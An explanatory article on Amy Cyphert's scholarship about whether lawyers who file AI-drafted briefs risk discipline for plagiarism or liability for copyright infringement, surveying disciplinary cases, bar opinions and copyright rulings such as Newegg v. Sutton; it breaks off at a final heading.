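# Amy Cyphert on Plagiarism and Copyright Infringement in AI-Written Legal Documents

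## Cyphert's two questions about lawyers who file AI-written text

Many American lawyers now draft court documents with generative AI, software that produces new text or other content on request. Software that writes text, such as ChatGPT, uses a language model, which predicts each next piece of text from patterns learned from a very large body of earlier writing. Much of what lawyers draft this way ends up in briefs, the written arguments they file with a court (here including motions and similar filings). Cyphert (2024), in *Generative AI, Plagiarism, and Copyright Infringement in Legal Documents*, asks whether a lawyer who files such text could face professional discipline for plagiarism, and whether that lawyer could be liable for copyright infringement. Cyphert thinks both outcomes are unlikely, but warns that authorities disagree about plagiarism and calls copyright liability "absolutely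 possible".

Amy Cyphert is an associate professor at the West Virginia University (WVU) College of Law. According to the WVU faculty profile *Amy Cyphert*, Cyphert graduated from Harvard Law School in 2005, clerked for a federal judge in New York and then worked at the firm WilmerHale as a senior litigation associate, focusing on complex commercial cases. Cyphert's courses now include appellate advocacy, artificial intelligence and the law, and professional responsibility, which covers the ethics rules that bind lawyers.

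Cyphert (2021), in *A Human Being Wrote This Law Review Article*, examined what would happen when lawyers started using GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, before ChatGPT existed. The article assessed GPT-3 against three of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers once a state adopts them. The three rules cover competence, supervision of nonlawyer assistance, and bias. From the supervision rule, Cyphert drew a duty that still underlies most advice to lawyers using AI: a lawyer should never assume the machine's writing is acceptable and should review it carefully before a client or a court sees it. The main worry in 2021 was biased and toxic output. The article's three rules did not include Model Rule 8.4(c), which forbids dishonesty, fraud, deceit and misrepresentation, and which a plagiarism charge would most naturally fall under.

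By 2024 the profession was worried about a different problem, which was that language models sometimes "hallucinate", or confidently state falsehoods. In law, the typical falsehood is a citation to a case that does not exist. *From Competence to Excellence*, an article on how Utah's law schools teach AI, cites two well-known examples from 2023. In Mata v. Avianca, a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers over invented decisions, and in People v. Crabill, Colorado suspended a lawyer for citing fictitious cases. In another case the article describes, a lawyer told the court they were "unfamiliar with AI systems" but still paid a $2,000 sanction.

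The problem has grown since. *ChatGPT Is Not a Lawyer* (Cheng and Marquetti, 2026) cites a database that had collected more than 900 cases worldwide with AI-generated errors by March 2026. In *Justices ask lawyer about 'significant errors' in AI filing*, Dickerson (2026) reported in October that the justices of the West Virginia Supreme Court, in Cyphert's own state, had confronted a lawyer over "fabricated" syllabus points, the numbered statements of law that the court writes for its opinions. Cyphert did not dispute that such cases deserve attention, but the 2024 article, an invited symposium paper, set them aside to look at issues that Cyphert thought lawyers had overlooked.

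### Plagiarism and infringement are different wrongs

Plagiarism means presenting another's words or ideas as one's own, whether or not they are under copyright. Copyright infringement means copying protected expression, or using it in another way the law reserves to its owner, without permission or a legal defence. A writer who credits the source avoids plagiarism but may still infringe copyright.

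Suppose a lawyer lifts two paragraphs from a judge's opinion and drops them into a brief with no quotation marks and no citation. There is no infringement, because nobody owns a copyright in American judges' opinions; the US Supreme Court restated that old rule in 2020, in Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org. But a reader will take the reasoning for the lawyer's own, and that may be plagiarism. (It is also poor advocacy, since the same paragraphs would carry more weight with the judge's name on them.)

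Now suppose the lawyer copies a whole magazine article, credits the author and the magazine, and files it with a motion. The credit means there is no plagiarism, but there may well be infringement unless the owner gave permission or the copying counts as fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts judge fair use by four statutory factors. Court filings are not exempt from copyright law, as Trokenheim (2026) points out in *Lawyers, Beware the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, though lawyers may assume they are.

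A single passage can be both plagiarism and copyright infringement. If a draft contains three sentences from another firm's brief, unmarked and uncredited, the lawyer who files it may have both problems. Whether the copying is plagiarism depends on what readers of briefs expect, while infringement depends on whether the sentences are original enough to be protected, how much the lawyer took, and whether the use was fair.

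The essay *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI* also separates plagiarism from copyright infringement, in academic writing, by the purpose of the rules against each. Copyright protects the economic incentive to create new works, while norms against plagiarism protect honesty about where material came from. The essay adds a third category, norms of quality such as verifying what one asserts, which covers the invented citations. A lawyer who has confirmed that every citation in a draft is sound may still not know whether the surrounding paragraphs are someone else's. The essay treats the protection against plagiarism as "nonlegal", which is mostly true for scholars but less so for lawyers, because the body that regulates their licences can treat an uncredited passage as dishonesty.

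### How a language model drafts a brief

A lawyer who signs an AI-written draft may be unable to say where a sentence in it came from because of how the model produces text. Cyphert explained to lawyers in 2021 that GPT-3 takes a few lines of input and predicts the words that will follow, an explanation that is still broadly correct. If a lawyer asks for a motion to exclude an expert witness, the model uses the words of the request to calculate how likely each possible next piece of text is. It selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text until the motion is complete.

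The likelihoods come from the model's parameters, numerical values that training adjusts until the predictions fit the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. About 60% of its training set came from Common Crawl, a scrape of nearly a trillion words from the web, with sources ranging from the New York Times to Reddit. The rest included Wikipedia and books. GPT-3's successors write far better, but the basic procedure is the same. Some of the training text was under copyright, and much of it was the kind of writing a lawyer might want to borrow.

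A firm can also train a model further on its own documents. Cyphert's examples are a cache of purchasing contracts or of motions in limine (requests to keep certain evidence from the jury), which would teach the model to write such documents in the firm's preferred style. A sentence the model produces could then also come from the firm's own lawyers, past or present.

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), a group of 37 that includes Cyphert, stress that a single training document can't be cleanly picked out of a model's parameters as it could be from a database. Most of what a useful model learns is general patterns, and most of its sentences are new combinations. But models also memorize some training text, meaning they retain it in a form that allows near-exact reconstruction. A smooth paragraph in a draft may therefore be a stock legal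 formula, a new composition or a page of somebody's treatise, and it will look the same in each case. Unlike an associate who copied the page, a lawyer who used a model may not know that the text was copied.

The Ontario Bar Association warns lawyers that AI output can include passages copied or closely paraphrased from copyrighted material, and that it might not name its sources. Tools that search a legal database and attach links help in part, because lawyers can see which case supports a proposition. But the links don't show who first wrote the sentence stating it.

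The origins of AI-written text may become even harder to trace. Cyphert wrote *AI Cannibalism and the Law* (2024) with Sean Tu and Sam Perl about what happens when models train on the output of other models. According to the abstract, in WVU Law Library's *Professors Amy Cyphert and Sean Tu to Publish New Article on AI* (2023), AI-written text will make up an ever larger share of future training sets. Cyphert and her co-authors are concerned with accuracy and the development of the law, but the same trend also means that a sentence a lawyer is wondering about could come from an earlier model's version of a human author's work, without the author's name.

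### Why Cyphert thinks discipline for plagiarism unlikely

Cyphert gives several reasons, chiefly that lawyers copy all the time. They work from forms and reuse boilerplate, the standard wording that passes from one document to the next. *Plagiarism and the Practice of Law*, a piece from Maryland's state bar association (MSBA), goes further and describes plagiarism in practice as "encouraged, not frowned upon". Publishers sell books of forms expecting lawyers to use them repeatedly and never cite them.

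This is a good reason for boilerplate. Plagiarism is a kind of deception, and boilerplate deceives no one, because no judge thinks the lawyer composed the standard paragraph on jurisdiction. But a language model also produces the argument section of a brief in the same draft, and the reason applies less clearly there, because a judge or a paying client might well think the analysis is the lawyer's own.

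Cyphert has different doubts about that part of the work. A second article she wrote with Tu and Perl, in the same 2024 issue of the Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology, divides a lawyer's job into searching for law, creating arguments and writing. Its abstract, in WVU Law Library's *Professors Amy Cyphert and Sean Tu Will Publish New Scholarship on AI*, says that AI may be important for first drafts, but that relying on it too heavily could impede lawyers' creative process and harm the profession. This objection is about quality, so it could apply even to a brief with no borrowed sentences. But the defence from boilerplate is also weakest for a lawyer who has AI produce the whole argument.

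It is also unclear whom the lawyer would be plagiarising. If the model has reproduced a human author's passage, the lawyer would be plagiarising that author, even without having seen the original. If the passage is new, its only source is the software, and using software without saying so probably does not wrong anyone in the way that taking a colleague's work does. A court might still object, but its complaint would be about the lawyer's failure to disclose the software.

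Cyphert warns that courts and disciplinary agencies have reached "surprisingly different conclusions" about what counts as plagiarism in legal practice and whether it is permissible. Her answer of "unlikely" is therefore an estimate for the profession as a whole, and the risk to a particular lawyer depends on who judges the case.

### Why copyright liability is unlikely but possible

Cyphert names two circumstances that would make copyright liability more likely. One is that lawyers do not understand that these tools can reproduce copyrighted text verbatim. A lawyer who does not know this will not check for copied passages, and will sign and file any that appear. The lawyer can still be liable, because US copyright law does not require the owner to prove that the copier meant to infringe.

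The other circumstance is that courts accept the most aggressive arguments copyright owners have made in their lawsuits against AI companies. One such argument is that everything a model produces is a derivative work, meaning a new work based on an existing one, which only the existing work's copyright owner may authorise. If courts agreed, a brief could infringe without resembling any particular text in the training set, so checking it would not help. Courts had so far rejected that argument when Bogen and colleagues wrote. In June 2025, two federal judges in California also held that training a model can be fair use, though Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* describes those rulings as concerning models that do not substantially reproduce what they trained on.

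So the second danger looks smaller than when Cyphert wrote, and the first looks about the same. But the reasoning in those two rulings would not cover a verbatim passage in a filed brief.

### What Cyphert has written since

Cyphert does not seem to have returned to the plagiarism question, since no later title on WVU College of Law's publication list is about it. Copyright does come up again, but in relation to the companies that build models and the officials who might regulate them. Bogen and colleagues say that courts are less likely to find fair use where a model's output is substantially similar to the original, unless the output parodies or comments on it. The paper does not discuss lawyers' briefs, but the point is relevant to them because a brief seldom parodies or comments on the text it borrows. *Confronting the Challenges of Regulating Artificial Intelligence* treats copyright,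 like antitrust and privacy law, as existing law that will regulate AI to some extent if Congress does not.

Cyphert's most recent work on courts is a co-written white paper that draws on interviews with 13 state and federal judges. WVU Today's *WVU legal expert finds judges cautiously adopting AI while guarding human authority* reported on it in April 2026. Some of the judges already used generative AI to summarise long documents or prepare questions for oral argument, and many compared it to a junior assistant. All 13 raised concerns about hallucinations. The other risks in the report are damage to public trust and the exposure of confidential material that people type into the tools, and it does not list copied language as a risk.

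## When courts and bar authorities punish copied language in a brief

American courts were punishing lawyers for copied briefs long before language models could write them. The usual charge is dishonesty or misrepresentation under Model Rule 8.4(c). The rule does not mention plagiarism, so a court that applies it has to identify whom the lawyer misled and about what.

In *Iowa Supreme Court Board of Professional Ethics and Conduct v. Lane*, an opinion by Streit (2002), the Iowa Supreme Court suspended William Lane's licence for six months. Lane had copied 18 pages of a brief from a legal treatise and then asked for fees for 80 hours spent preparing it. The court took the standard view that this plagiarism was a misrepresentation to the court. On this theory, the lawyer deceives the judge about who wrote the words.

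Rule 8.4(c) does not specify a state of mind, but the definition that courts often take from *Black's Law Dictionary* limits plagiarism to the "deliberate and knowing" presentation of someone else's work as one's own. Lane knew he was copying, so the court did not have to decide whether a lawyer can plagiarise by accident.

### The case of Peter Cannon

In 2006 Peter Cannon, a lawyer in West Des Moines, Iowa, represented a defendant in a lawsuit that grew out of another man's bankruptcy. Cannon wanted the court to remove the bankruptcy trustee's lawyers for a conflict of interest, and he filed one brief before the hearing and another after it. The motion failed, but the judge, Paul Kilburg, had noticed how much research the briefs contained and ordered Cannon to certify who had written them. Cannon replied that he had prepared both but had "relied heavily" on an article that neither brief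 mentioned, written by William Schrag and Mark Haut, two lawyers at a New York firm.

Kilburg found the article online and compared the texts. According to the US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Iowa's *Order re Ruling on Motions for Sanctions* (2007), 17 of the first brief's 19 pages were verbatim excerpts. Cannon had added an introduction, a one-page argument and a conclusion. He had also cut two cases from a page-long string citation (a list of cases supporting a single point), both of which suggested a weaker duty of disclosure. The article explained that "some courts" disqualify lawyers only for actual conflicts of interest, while "other courts" do so for potential ones. Cannon deleted the paragraph about the first group and changed "other courts" to "most courts". That change would have misled the judge about the law even if Cannon had fully credited Schrag and Haut.

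Cannon conceded that he should have altered the borrowed text more. Kilburg answered that the wrong lay in passing off the authors' work as his own, "not in failing to adequately disguise their authorship". He also rejected Cannon's defence of the second brief, which borrowed the article's string citations but little of its prose, because a list of dozens of cases, each with a note on its relevance, can be original work too. Kilburg thought the bill of $5,737.50 for 25.5 hours was unreasonable. He ordered Cannon to give up the fee, which Cannon said he had already waived, to notify the two authors of the proceedings, and to take a law school course in professional responsibility. He ruled out an ordinary continuing-education class because Cannon did not seem to understand why plagiarism was wrong.

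The state's disciplinary process took three more years. Cannon and the disciplinary board first agreed on a public reprimand, but the Iowa Supreme Court refused to accept it because the record was too sparse. After a hearing, the grievance commission recommended a suspension of up to six months. The court imposed the public reprimand instead.

The court's opinion in *Iowa Supreme Court Attorney Disciplinary Board v. Cannon*, by Appel (2010), is the one that later writers quote most. Appel wrote that the ethics rules are not meant for a "gotcha" game with lawyers who merely cite badly, but that copying 17 pages of a published article almost word for word was a misrepresentation that violated Rule 8.4(c). The string citations troubled the court less than Kilburg, since such notes often just summarise cases. The court also disagreed with Kilburg about the bill, holding that the board had not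 proved an excessive fee. Cannon had testified that he went through some 32 boxes of documents and researched the cases before he ran out of time and took what the court called "a very unwise shortcut", and the commission had apparently believed him.

So Cannon was reprimanded for the copied brief, not for the money. The reprimand shows little about how careless copying is punished, though, because he admitted to the court that he had been dishonest, not just negligent.

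### Bar authorities that tolerate copying

The North Carolina State Bar took a different view in its 2008 Formal Ethics Opinion 14. A lawyer had copied eight pages word for word into a trial brief from an appellate brief that a lawyer at another firm had filed in an unrelated case, without asking the author's permission or giving credit. The State Bar found no violation and said that a lawyer who learned of the copying would have no duty to report it. It reasoned, mostly on practical grounds, that a system of precedent encourages lawyers to reuse arguments that have worked, that reuse lowers the client's bill, and that in many briefs nobody could trace where an argument began.

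The ruling is narrower than it looks, because the lawyer in the example had properly cited every judicial opinion, treatise and published work used in the brief. The State Bar therefore did not have to consider anything like Cannon's article. The State Bar also required a lawyer who copies from a brief to verify the citations in the copied pages, and called it "better, more professional practice" to credit the brief's author if the lawyer knows who that is. It added that a firm may not send clients a newsletter bought from a commercial publisher and present it as the work of its own lawyers, because that would mislead them. Presumably this is because clients, unlike judges reading a brief, take the text as evidence of what the firm knows.

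New York City Bar's *Formal Opinion 2018-3* (2018) covers treatises, articles and judicial opinions as well as briefs. The City Bar's central point is about what a signature means. A lawyer who signs a brief takes responsibility for its contentions and can face sanctions if they are frivolous, but does not claim to have written it. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lists what a lawyer certifies by signing, and originality is not on the list. Judges expect lawyers to borrow, so copying without attribution is not deceptive in itself. It violates Rule 8.4(c) if the lawyer leaves out the citation in order to mislead someone, or to support an inflated fee. (The opinion reached a wider public in 2024, when Reuters' *Did Winston & Strawn cross an ethics line* (2024) cited it in a dispute over that firm's copied filing.)

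The City Bar still advises lawyers to cite what they copy, especially published writings and judicial opinions. Scholars earn reputation rather than fees from their articles, and lose it when a brief leaves out their names. Copying from judicial opinions without a citation could confuse the law, because judges sometimes copy passages from the winning side's brief. If such a passage came from an earlier case that the judge would have distinguished, two decisions could end up with the same language and different holdings. Neither concern applies to old briefs, and the City Bar, unlike North Carolina, doesn't think readers expect lawyers to cite them.

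This depends on what judges expect, and the City Bar's own survey of the cases includes many who expected attribution. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit wrote in 2006 that citation is "absolutely required when language is borrowed". The City Bar acknowledged the problem and promised to revisit its opinion if the courts reached a consensus, since a lawyer who knows that the judge expects a citation and omits it anyway is very likely deceiving the judge on purpose.

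### What separates the outcomes

Copying another lawyer's brief is less risky than copying anything else, but courts have still disciplined lawyers in cases that involved it. The District of Columbia's highest court disbarred a lawyer named Ayeni, partly over a brief that was virtually identical to a codefendant's. Ohio's supreme court suspended another lawyer, Farmer, for two years in a case that also involved a copied brief. Both men had lied about their work. Ayeni claimed 19 hours for writing the brief, then denied having seen the original and said an intern had written his. Farmer won a client by criticizing the previous lawyer's brief, then filed the same brief again as his own.

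Two federal rulings from 2025, neither about AI, are harder to explain that way. Charles Oldfield, a law professor, discusses both on LexBlog. In Vallejo v. Neil Jones Food, a California judge found that a defence firm had taken at least a dozen paragraphs from another firm's motion and left in the name of the other case's plaintiff. The original motion had also lost, against the same lawyers the defence firm now faced. In the other case, the city of San Juan sued a group of oil companies with a 241-page complaint that the judge called "almost a carbon copy" of one filed by other Puerto Rican municipalities. It kept the class-action allegations, although San Juan's case was not a class action. The judge found a breach of the duties of competence and candour, and cited Rule 8.4(c). The judge wrote that using a template or following another lawyer's theory would have been acceptable. The misconduct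 was filing another lawyer's work verbatim, without attribution and apparently without reviewing it for the client.

Some courts have distinguished carelessness from plagiarism, though this is difficult in cases like these. A New York lawyer named Mundie adapted a colleague's model brief so hastily that he left in irrelevant facts. The federal appeals court in New York reprimanded him for this and for defaulting on dozens of other cases. It treated the brief as neglect and adopted a committee's finding that the copying "does not amount to plagiarism".

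The amount copied is a poor predictor of how courts and bar authorities will respond. North Carolina allowed eight copied pages. A court in the Virgin Islands found that a brief half copied from an earlier case did not breach the professional rules, though it warned the lawyer not to do it again. But a federal judge in Missouri expressed "strong disfavor" over one copied paragraph.

Whether a lawyer was candid explains more, at least about how severe the punishment is. When the court asked Lane for his sources, he took months to reply and then buried the treatise in a four-page, single-spaced list. Cannon named his article in his first answer. Appel said Lane's case was worse because Lane had concealed his source and charged an excessive fee. Cannon kept his licence despite a history of ethical problems.

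### Does the copying itself wrong anyone?

Scholars disagree about whether copying in a brief is an offence if the lawyer hasn't also lied or padded a bill. Abrams (2013), in *Plagiarism in Lawyers' Advocacy*, thinks it is, and would add a charge under Model Rule 8.4(d), which forbids conduct "prejudicial to the administration of justice". Rule 8.4(c) is mainly about the character of the lawyer's conduct, and 8.4(d) about its effect on the courts. A judge who adopts a passage from a plagiarised brief unknowingly plagiarises too. The judge may also misjudge the argument by mistaking a neutral expert's analysis for a paid advocate's reasoning. The extra charge could matter to the lawyer because breaking a second rule can bring a heavier sanction. Abrams conceded that courts had not yet considered plagiarism under 8.4(d).

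Carter (2019), in *The Case for Plagiarism*, finds the reasoning in Cannon circular because the court punished the plagiarism as a misrepresentation, but considered it a misrepresentation because it was plagiarism. Carter prefers Judge Richard Posner's test, which asks whether the audience relies on the work's originality to its own detriment. A professor relies on it in this way when giving a copied essay a better grade than it deserves. A judge should rule the same way whoever wrote the argument, and several judges who scolded plagiarists said that the copying had not affected their decisions. A judge might think more highly of a lawyer who seems to write well, but nobody objects when partners file briefs that their associates wrote or when judges sign opinions that their clerks drafted.

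Carter also argues that naming a source can make an argument less persuasive, for instance if it comes from a distant lower court. This weakens Carter's case. If a judge would give the argument less weight on learning where it came from, then leaving out the source has affected the judge's thinking, which looks a lot like the reliance that Carter says does not exist.

Boyd and Frye (2021), in *Plagiarism Pedagogy*, go further and argue that a lawyer who doesn't plagiarise is committing malpractice. They reason that clients pay for results and should not pay for twenty hours of original prose when they could have a good brief in an hour. In their view, Lane deserved his suspension for fraudulent billing, but the Iowa justices were hypocrites to call his conduct plagiarism, because their own clerks draft opinions for them. This argument is persuasive about Lane but less so about Cannon, whom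 the same court reprimanded after the charge of overbilling had failed. Boyd and Frye also object to a 2019 ruling against the lawyers for Michael Flynn, President Trump's former national security adviser. The judge criticised them for lifting passages from another group's brief, even though they had included a hyperlink to it.

The most sympathetic argument for copying is that it helps people who can't afford lawyers. Carter cites polling in which two-thirds of Americans said they would struggle to find $1,000, and gives the example of a rural public defender who copies a national advocacy group's brief for a client with no money. Drafting software strengthens the argument because it can give a legal-aid lawyer a first draft in minutes, and having to trace the origin of every sentence would use up much of the time saved. The profession also lets partners sign what associates write, so it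 would need to justify objecting to software. But the argument assumes that the draft is good and that the saving reaches the client.

Oldfield replies to Carter that copying saves money but omitting credit does not, and that adding a citation is easy. Carter anticipates this and answers that judges tend to skip long quotations. Oldfield seems to have the stronger argument when the lawyer knows the source, because a short citation costs almost nothing. The reply may not work at all for AI-written text, because the lawyer may not know there is anything to cite.

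### Signing text of unknown origin

Suppose a lawyer files an AI-written draft without knowing that two pages of it come from someone's treatise. In the City Bar's view, signing a brief is not a claim to have written it, so the lawyer has made no false statement. Under the Iowa court's theory, filing a brief implies that the lawyer wrote it, which is false for the treatise pages and arguably for the rest of the draft. But that implication would also be false whenever a partner signs a brief that an associate wrote, and no court seems willing to treat those briefs as misrepresentations.

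Even on the Iowa theory, it is hard to see how a lawyer could deceive a judge about a fact the lawyer doesn't know. Lane and Cannon knew that they were copying, and the lawyer with the AI draft does not. Abrams notes that courts may infer what a lawyer knows from the circumstances, and that nobody who has been through law school can plausibly claim not to know what plagiarism is. But a lawyer can know what plagiarism is without knowing that a draft contains copied language. A court could still infer that the lawyer knew of the copying if, for example, the lawyer had asked the model to write like a particular treatise, or had noticed a suspiciously polished passage and chosen not to look it up.

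Rule 8.4(d) fits unknowing copying better, because a judge who adopts the passage is in the same position whether or not the lawyer knew it was copied. But Abrams also defines plagiarism as deliberate and knowing, so it would be a stretch to cite Abrams in support of punishing an accident. Carter, Boyd and Frye would see no offence as long as the brief served the client and the lawyer did not bill for hours the software saved. North Carolina's opinion is less reassuring than it seems, because the lawyer in its example had cited every published source, and a lawyer with an AI draft can't be sure of having done that.

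If a judge ordered this lawyer to certify who wrote the brief, as Kilburg ordered Cannon to, the safe answer would be that a language model drafted it and that the lawyer cannot say where its sentences came from. Claiming to have written it would be a lie and would make the case much more like Lane's.

### The first rulings on AI and authorship

Most sanctions over AI-drafted filings are for false quotations or authorities, not for plagiarism in the surrounding text. A California appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $7,500 in December 2025 over a brief with fabricated quotations. Bloomberg Government's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) reported that the justices held the signing lawyer responsible for the brief's content whether or not AI had produced it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a similar ruling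 in Delaware, where a federal magistrate judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers over legal authorities that AI had invented.

A New York trial judge did address both AI and plagiarism in January 2026 (Kevins, 2026). In *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.*, a lawsuit over a house that collapsed during construction, the architect's lawyers filed a brief that copied large parts of one from an unrelated case, including citations to nonexistent cases. The judge in that earlier case had already condemned the original brief for those citations. The junior associate who filed the copy denied using AI and said the brief had appeared on Westlaw, a legal database. Kevins thought it more likely, and "maybe even slightly less offensive", that the associate had relied on AI research and trusted a well-written result.

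Kevins applied the City Bar's opinion. The associate had left out the citations intentionally, but Kevins was not persuaded that the associate meant to deceive anyone, so she found no violation of Rule 8.4. The copying still broke the rules on competence, diligence, frivolous arguments and candour, because nobody had checked the borrowed text or fitted it to the case. The supervising lawyer and the firm also broke rules, including the duty to supervise. Kevins struck the brief, fined the associate and the supervisor $1,000 each, and ordered the firm to pay $8,000 towards the other side's legal costs. She did not refer anyone for discipline, consistent with Cyphert's view that discipline for plagiarism is unlikely. Because the associate knew where the text came from, the ruling does not settle what happens when a model reproduces a passage and the lawyer does not know it was copied.

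Some courts have made the question of authorship easier by requiring lawyers to disclose AI use. Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025) reports on a lawyer who used ChatGPT to prepare parts of a client's sworn declaration. A local rule of the federal court in northern Texas requires disclosure, and Judge Ed Kinkeade held that by not disclosing, the lawyer had certified that he had not used generative AI. Kinkeade ordered him to pay the other side's costs of replying and to take two hours of classes on AI. The lawyer was also at fault for artificial quotations in the declaration that had no evidence behind them. But under such a rule, a lawyer who files an AI-written brief without disclosing it misrepresents how it was made, even if every sentence is new.

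## When copying a brief infringes copyright

Disclosing that a language model wrote a brief answers a charge of dishonesty but not a claim of copyright infringement. That claim belongs to the owner of the copied text, and a bar authority that tolerates copying cannot waive it. Under the US Supreme Court's test in Feist v. Rural Telephone (1991), the owner must prove that they hold a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. The lawyer can then argue that the copying was fair use.

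Direct evidence of copying is rare, so copyright owners usually prove it by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two texts are too similar for coincidence. This is harder with legal writing, because two lawyers who discuss the same case will both echo the judge's words. The trial court in Thomson Reuters v. Ross addressed this problem by comparing three texts. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had trained its AI legal search engine on questions that contractors wrote from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors place above each opinion. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, the court compared 2,830 of those questions with the headnotes and the opinions. It found that 2,243 of the headnotes had been copied, because the questions closely followed their wording but not the wording of the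 opinions. The same comparison would work on a suspicious paragraph in a brief. If the paragraph matches a treatise much better than it matches the cases, it probably came from the treatise.

### Which legal writing copyright covers

To be original, a work need only be composed independently and with a little creativity, as most briefs, treatises and law review articles are. Anyone may copy statutes, judicial opinions and the syllabus points that West Virginia's justices write for their own opinions.

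A publisher's headnotes to the same opinions can be protected by copyright. In September 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit found a "creative spark" in Westlaw's headnotes, in an opinion by Montgomery-Reeves (2026), *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. It did so even though Westlaw tells its editors to keep generally to the court's language and, where possible, to 800 characters. Stephanos Bibas, the judge who had ruled for Thomson Reuters in the lower court, went further and would protect even a headnote taken word for word from an opinion. In a passage that ABA Journal quotes, he compared the editor to a sculptor, who owns the statue but not the marble. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the Third Circuit did not decide whether verbatim headnotes are protected, because none of the 2,243 headnotes was a verbatim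 copy.

Copyright in a brief doesn't cover facts, legal rules, quotations from cases, or wording so standard that nobody can claim to have originated it. Under the merger doctrine, it also doesn't protect the wording of a rule that can be stated in only a few ways, since owning the words would amount to owning the rule. The familiar paragraph on when a court may grant summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) may well be unprotected. But Bibas rejected a merger defence for Westlaw's headnotes, so a lawyer can't assume that every short statement of law is free to copy.

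Lawyers who say that briefs are copyrightable usually cite White v. West, a 2014 decision by Judge Jed Rakoff in New York. Edward White, a lawyer, sued the owners of Westlaw and its rival Lexis for adding his briefs to their databases without permission. Rakoff described briefs as "functional presentations of fact and law", and later courts and litigants have read the decision as holding that copyright covers briefs. But Rakoff ruled against White, holding that the companies' use was fair because White had written the briefs to serve a client and the companies had turned them into a research tool. He also saw no market in which lawyers could realistically license their briefs. Because Rakoff decided the case on fair use, it is weaker authority on copyrightability than those who cite it suggest.

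The Seventh Circuit's 2024 decision in UIRC-GSA Holdings v. William Blair shows how little of a document copyright may protect when much of its language comes from earlier documents. UIRC had registered copyrights in two documents for a bond offering, and it sued an investment bank for reusing them with another client. UIRC had taken most of the language from an Idaho housing agency's documents. Its own additions were facts, short phrases and wording required by the documents' function, and the court held that copyright protected none of them.

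These were transactional documents, not briefs, but litigators also build new filings from old ones. A firm that sues over a motion assembled from earlier motions may own only the introduction and a few paragraphs of argument. This supports Cyphert's view that copyright liability is unlikely, at least for boilerplate. It supports that view much less for a passage copied from a treatise, which an expert probably wrote from scratch.

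### Newegg v. Ezra Sutton

The best-known ruling against a lawyer for copying a brief arose from a dispute between allies. Two companies, the online retailer Newegg and Sakar, had defeated the same patent lawsuit in Texas, and both appealed when the trial judge refused to award them their legal costs. Newegg agreed to show its draft appeal brief to Sakar's lawyer, Ezra Sutton, if he promised in writing not to copy from it. According to *Copying Another Attorney's Legal Brief is Not Fair Use* (Uffelman, Matheson and Kilaru, 2016), Sutton then filed a virtually identical brief one day before Newegg filed its own.

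Newegg sued Sutton in California. In *Newegg Inc. v. Ezra Sutton, P.A.* (2016), Judge Terry Hatter of the US District Court for the Central District of California noted that the parties did not dispute that Newegg owned a valid, registered copyright or that Sutton had copied substantial portions of the draft. The only remaining issue was fair use, which Sutton had the burden of proving.

Hatter weighed the first factor, the purpose and character of the use, heavily against Sutton. Both briefs were meant to persuade the same appeals court, and Sutton had made only "minor and cosmetic changes". The databases in White had done better on this factor because they used briefs for research. Lawyers also do better when they file someone's writing as evidence. In Bond v. Blum (2003), another federal appeals court found fair use when lawyers in a custody case filed a man's entire unpublished memoir,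 because they wanted it for the facts it revealed about him. The Supreme Court has since put more weight on whether two works share a purpose, in Warhol v. Goldsmith (2023), which probably strengthens this part of Hatter's reasoning.

Hatter found that the second factor, the nature of the copied work, slightly favored Sutton. A brief presents facts and law, and the Supreme Court has found a greater need to spread factual works than fiction. The third factor, the amount taken, weighed heavily against Sutton because he had copied most or all of the draft's substance. The fourth factor, harm to the market for the work, slightly favored him. Newegg had no evidence that it had ever sold or licensed a brief, or that anyone wanted to buy one.

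So two factors favoured each side, but Hatter gave more weight to purpose and amount, and Sutton lost. He had also relied on a rule of appellate procedure that allows one party to join or adopt parts of a co-party's brief. Hatter answered that copying the text went beyond that. (Sutton could apparently have had the benefit of much of Newegg's argument lawfully, by filing a short statement that Sakar adopted it.)

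Hatter's analysis of the four factors in Newegg doesn't depend on the broken promise, which he didn't mention. He also didn't count it against Sutton that the draft was unpublished, though courts often do. His reasoning would apply to any lawyer who files most of another lawyer's brief for the same purpose. The ruling is limited more by how much Sutton took, and because one trial judge's order does not bind other courts.

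A lawyer who files two borrowed paragraphs would have a better argument on the third factor than Sutton did, and might well win. But publishers sell treatises to lawyers, so the fourth factor, which helped Sutton, could count against a lawyer who copied from a treatise, whether directly or through a language model.

### A motion copied within a day

Another court nearly had to decide the same question in 2024, in the dispute over Winston & Strawn's copied filing. Hsuanyeh Law Group's *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2023) gives one side's account. Hsuanyeh, a Boston firm with six attorneys, and Winston, which had about 1,000, were defending different companies against the same patent owner in Texas. The court had joined the two cases, but the defendants had not agreed to work together. On 23 August 2023 Hsuanyeh filed a motion. A Winston partner in Shanghai sent Hsuanyeh's founder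 a screenshot of its first page on WeChat and called the motion "impressive". The next day Winston filed what Hsuanyeh describes as a nearly verbatim copy, including the introduction.

The patent owner pointed out the copying in its response to the motion. Hsuanyeh's founder sent the partner four messages about it. According to the complaint, the partner removed him as a contact without answering. Winston's assistant general counsel eventually replied. According to Hsuanyeh, the letter did not argue fair use and discussed only how much money the claim might be worth. Hsuanyeh sued Winston and four of its lawyers, two of them associates, in New York on 26 December 2023.

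The parties settled before any ruling, and the judge closed the case in April 2024. Bloomberg Law (2024) noted that no federal appeals court seemed to have decided how copyright applies to legal briefs. If the case had continued, Winston could have argued that much of the motion was law, fact and template language. But Newegg would have been a serious obstacle to a fair use defense, because here too one defendant's lawyers had allegedly copied nearly the whole document and used it for the same purpose.

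### What an infringer might owe

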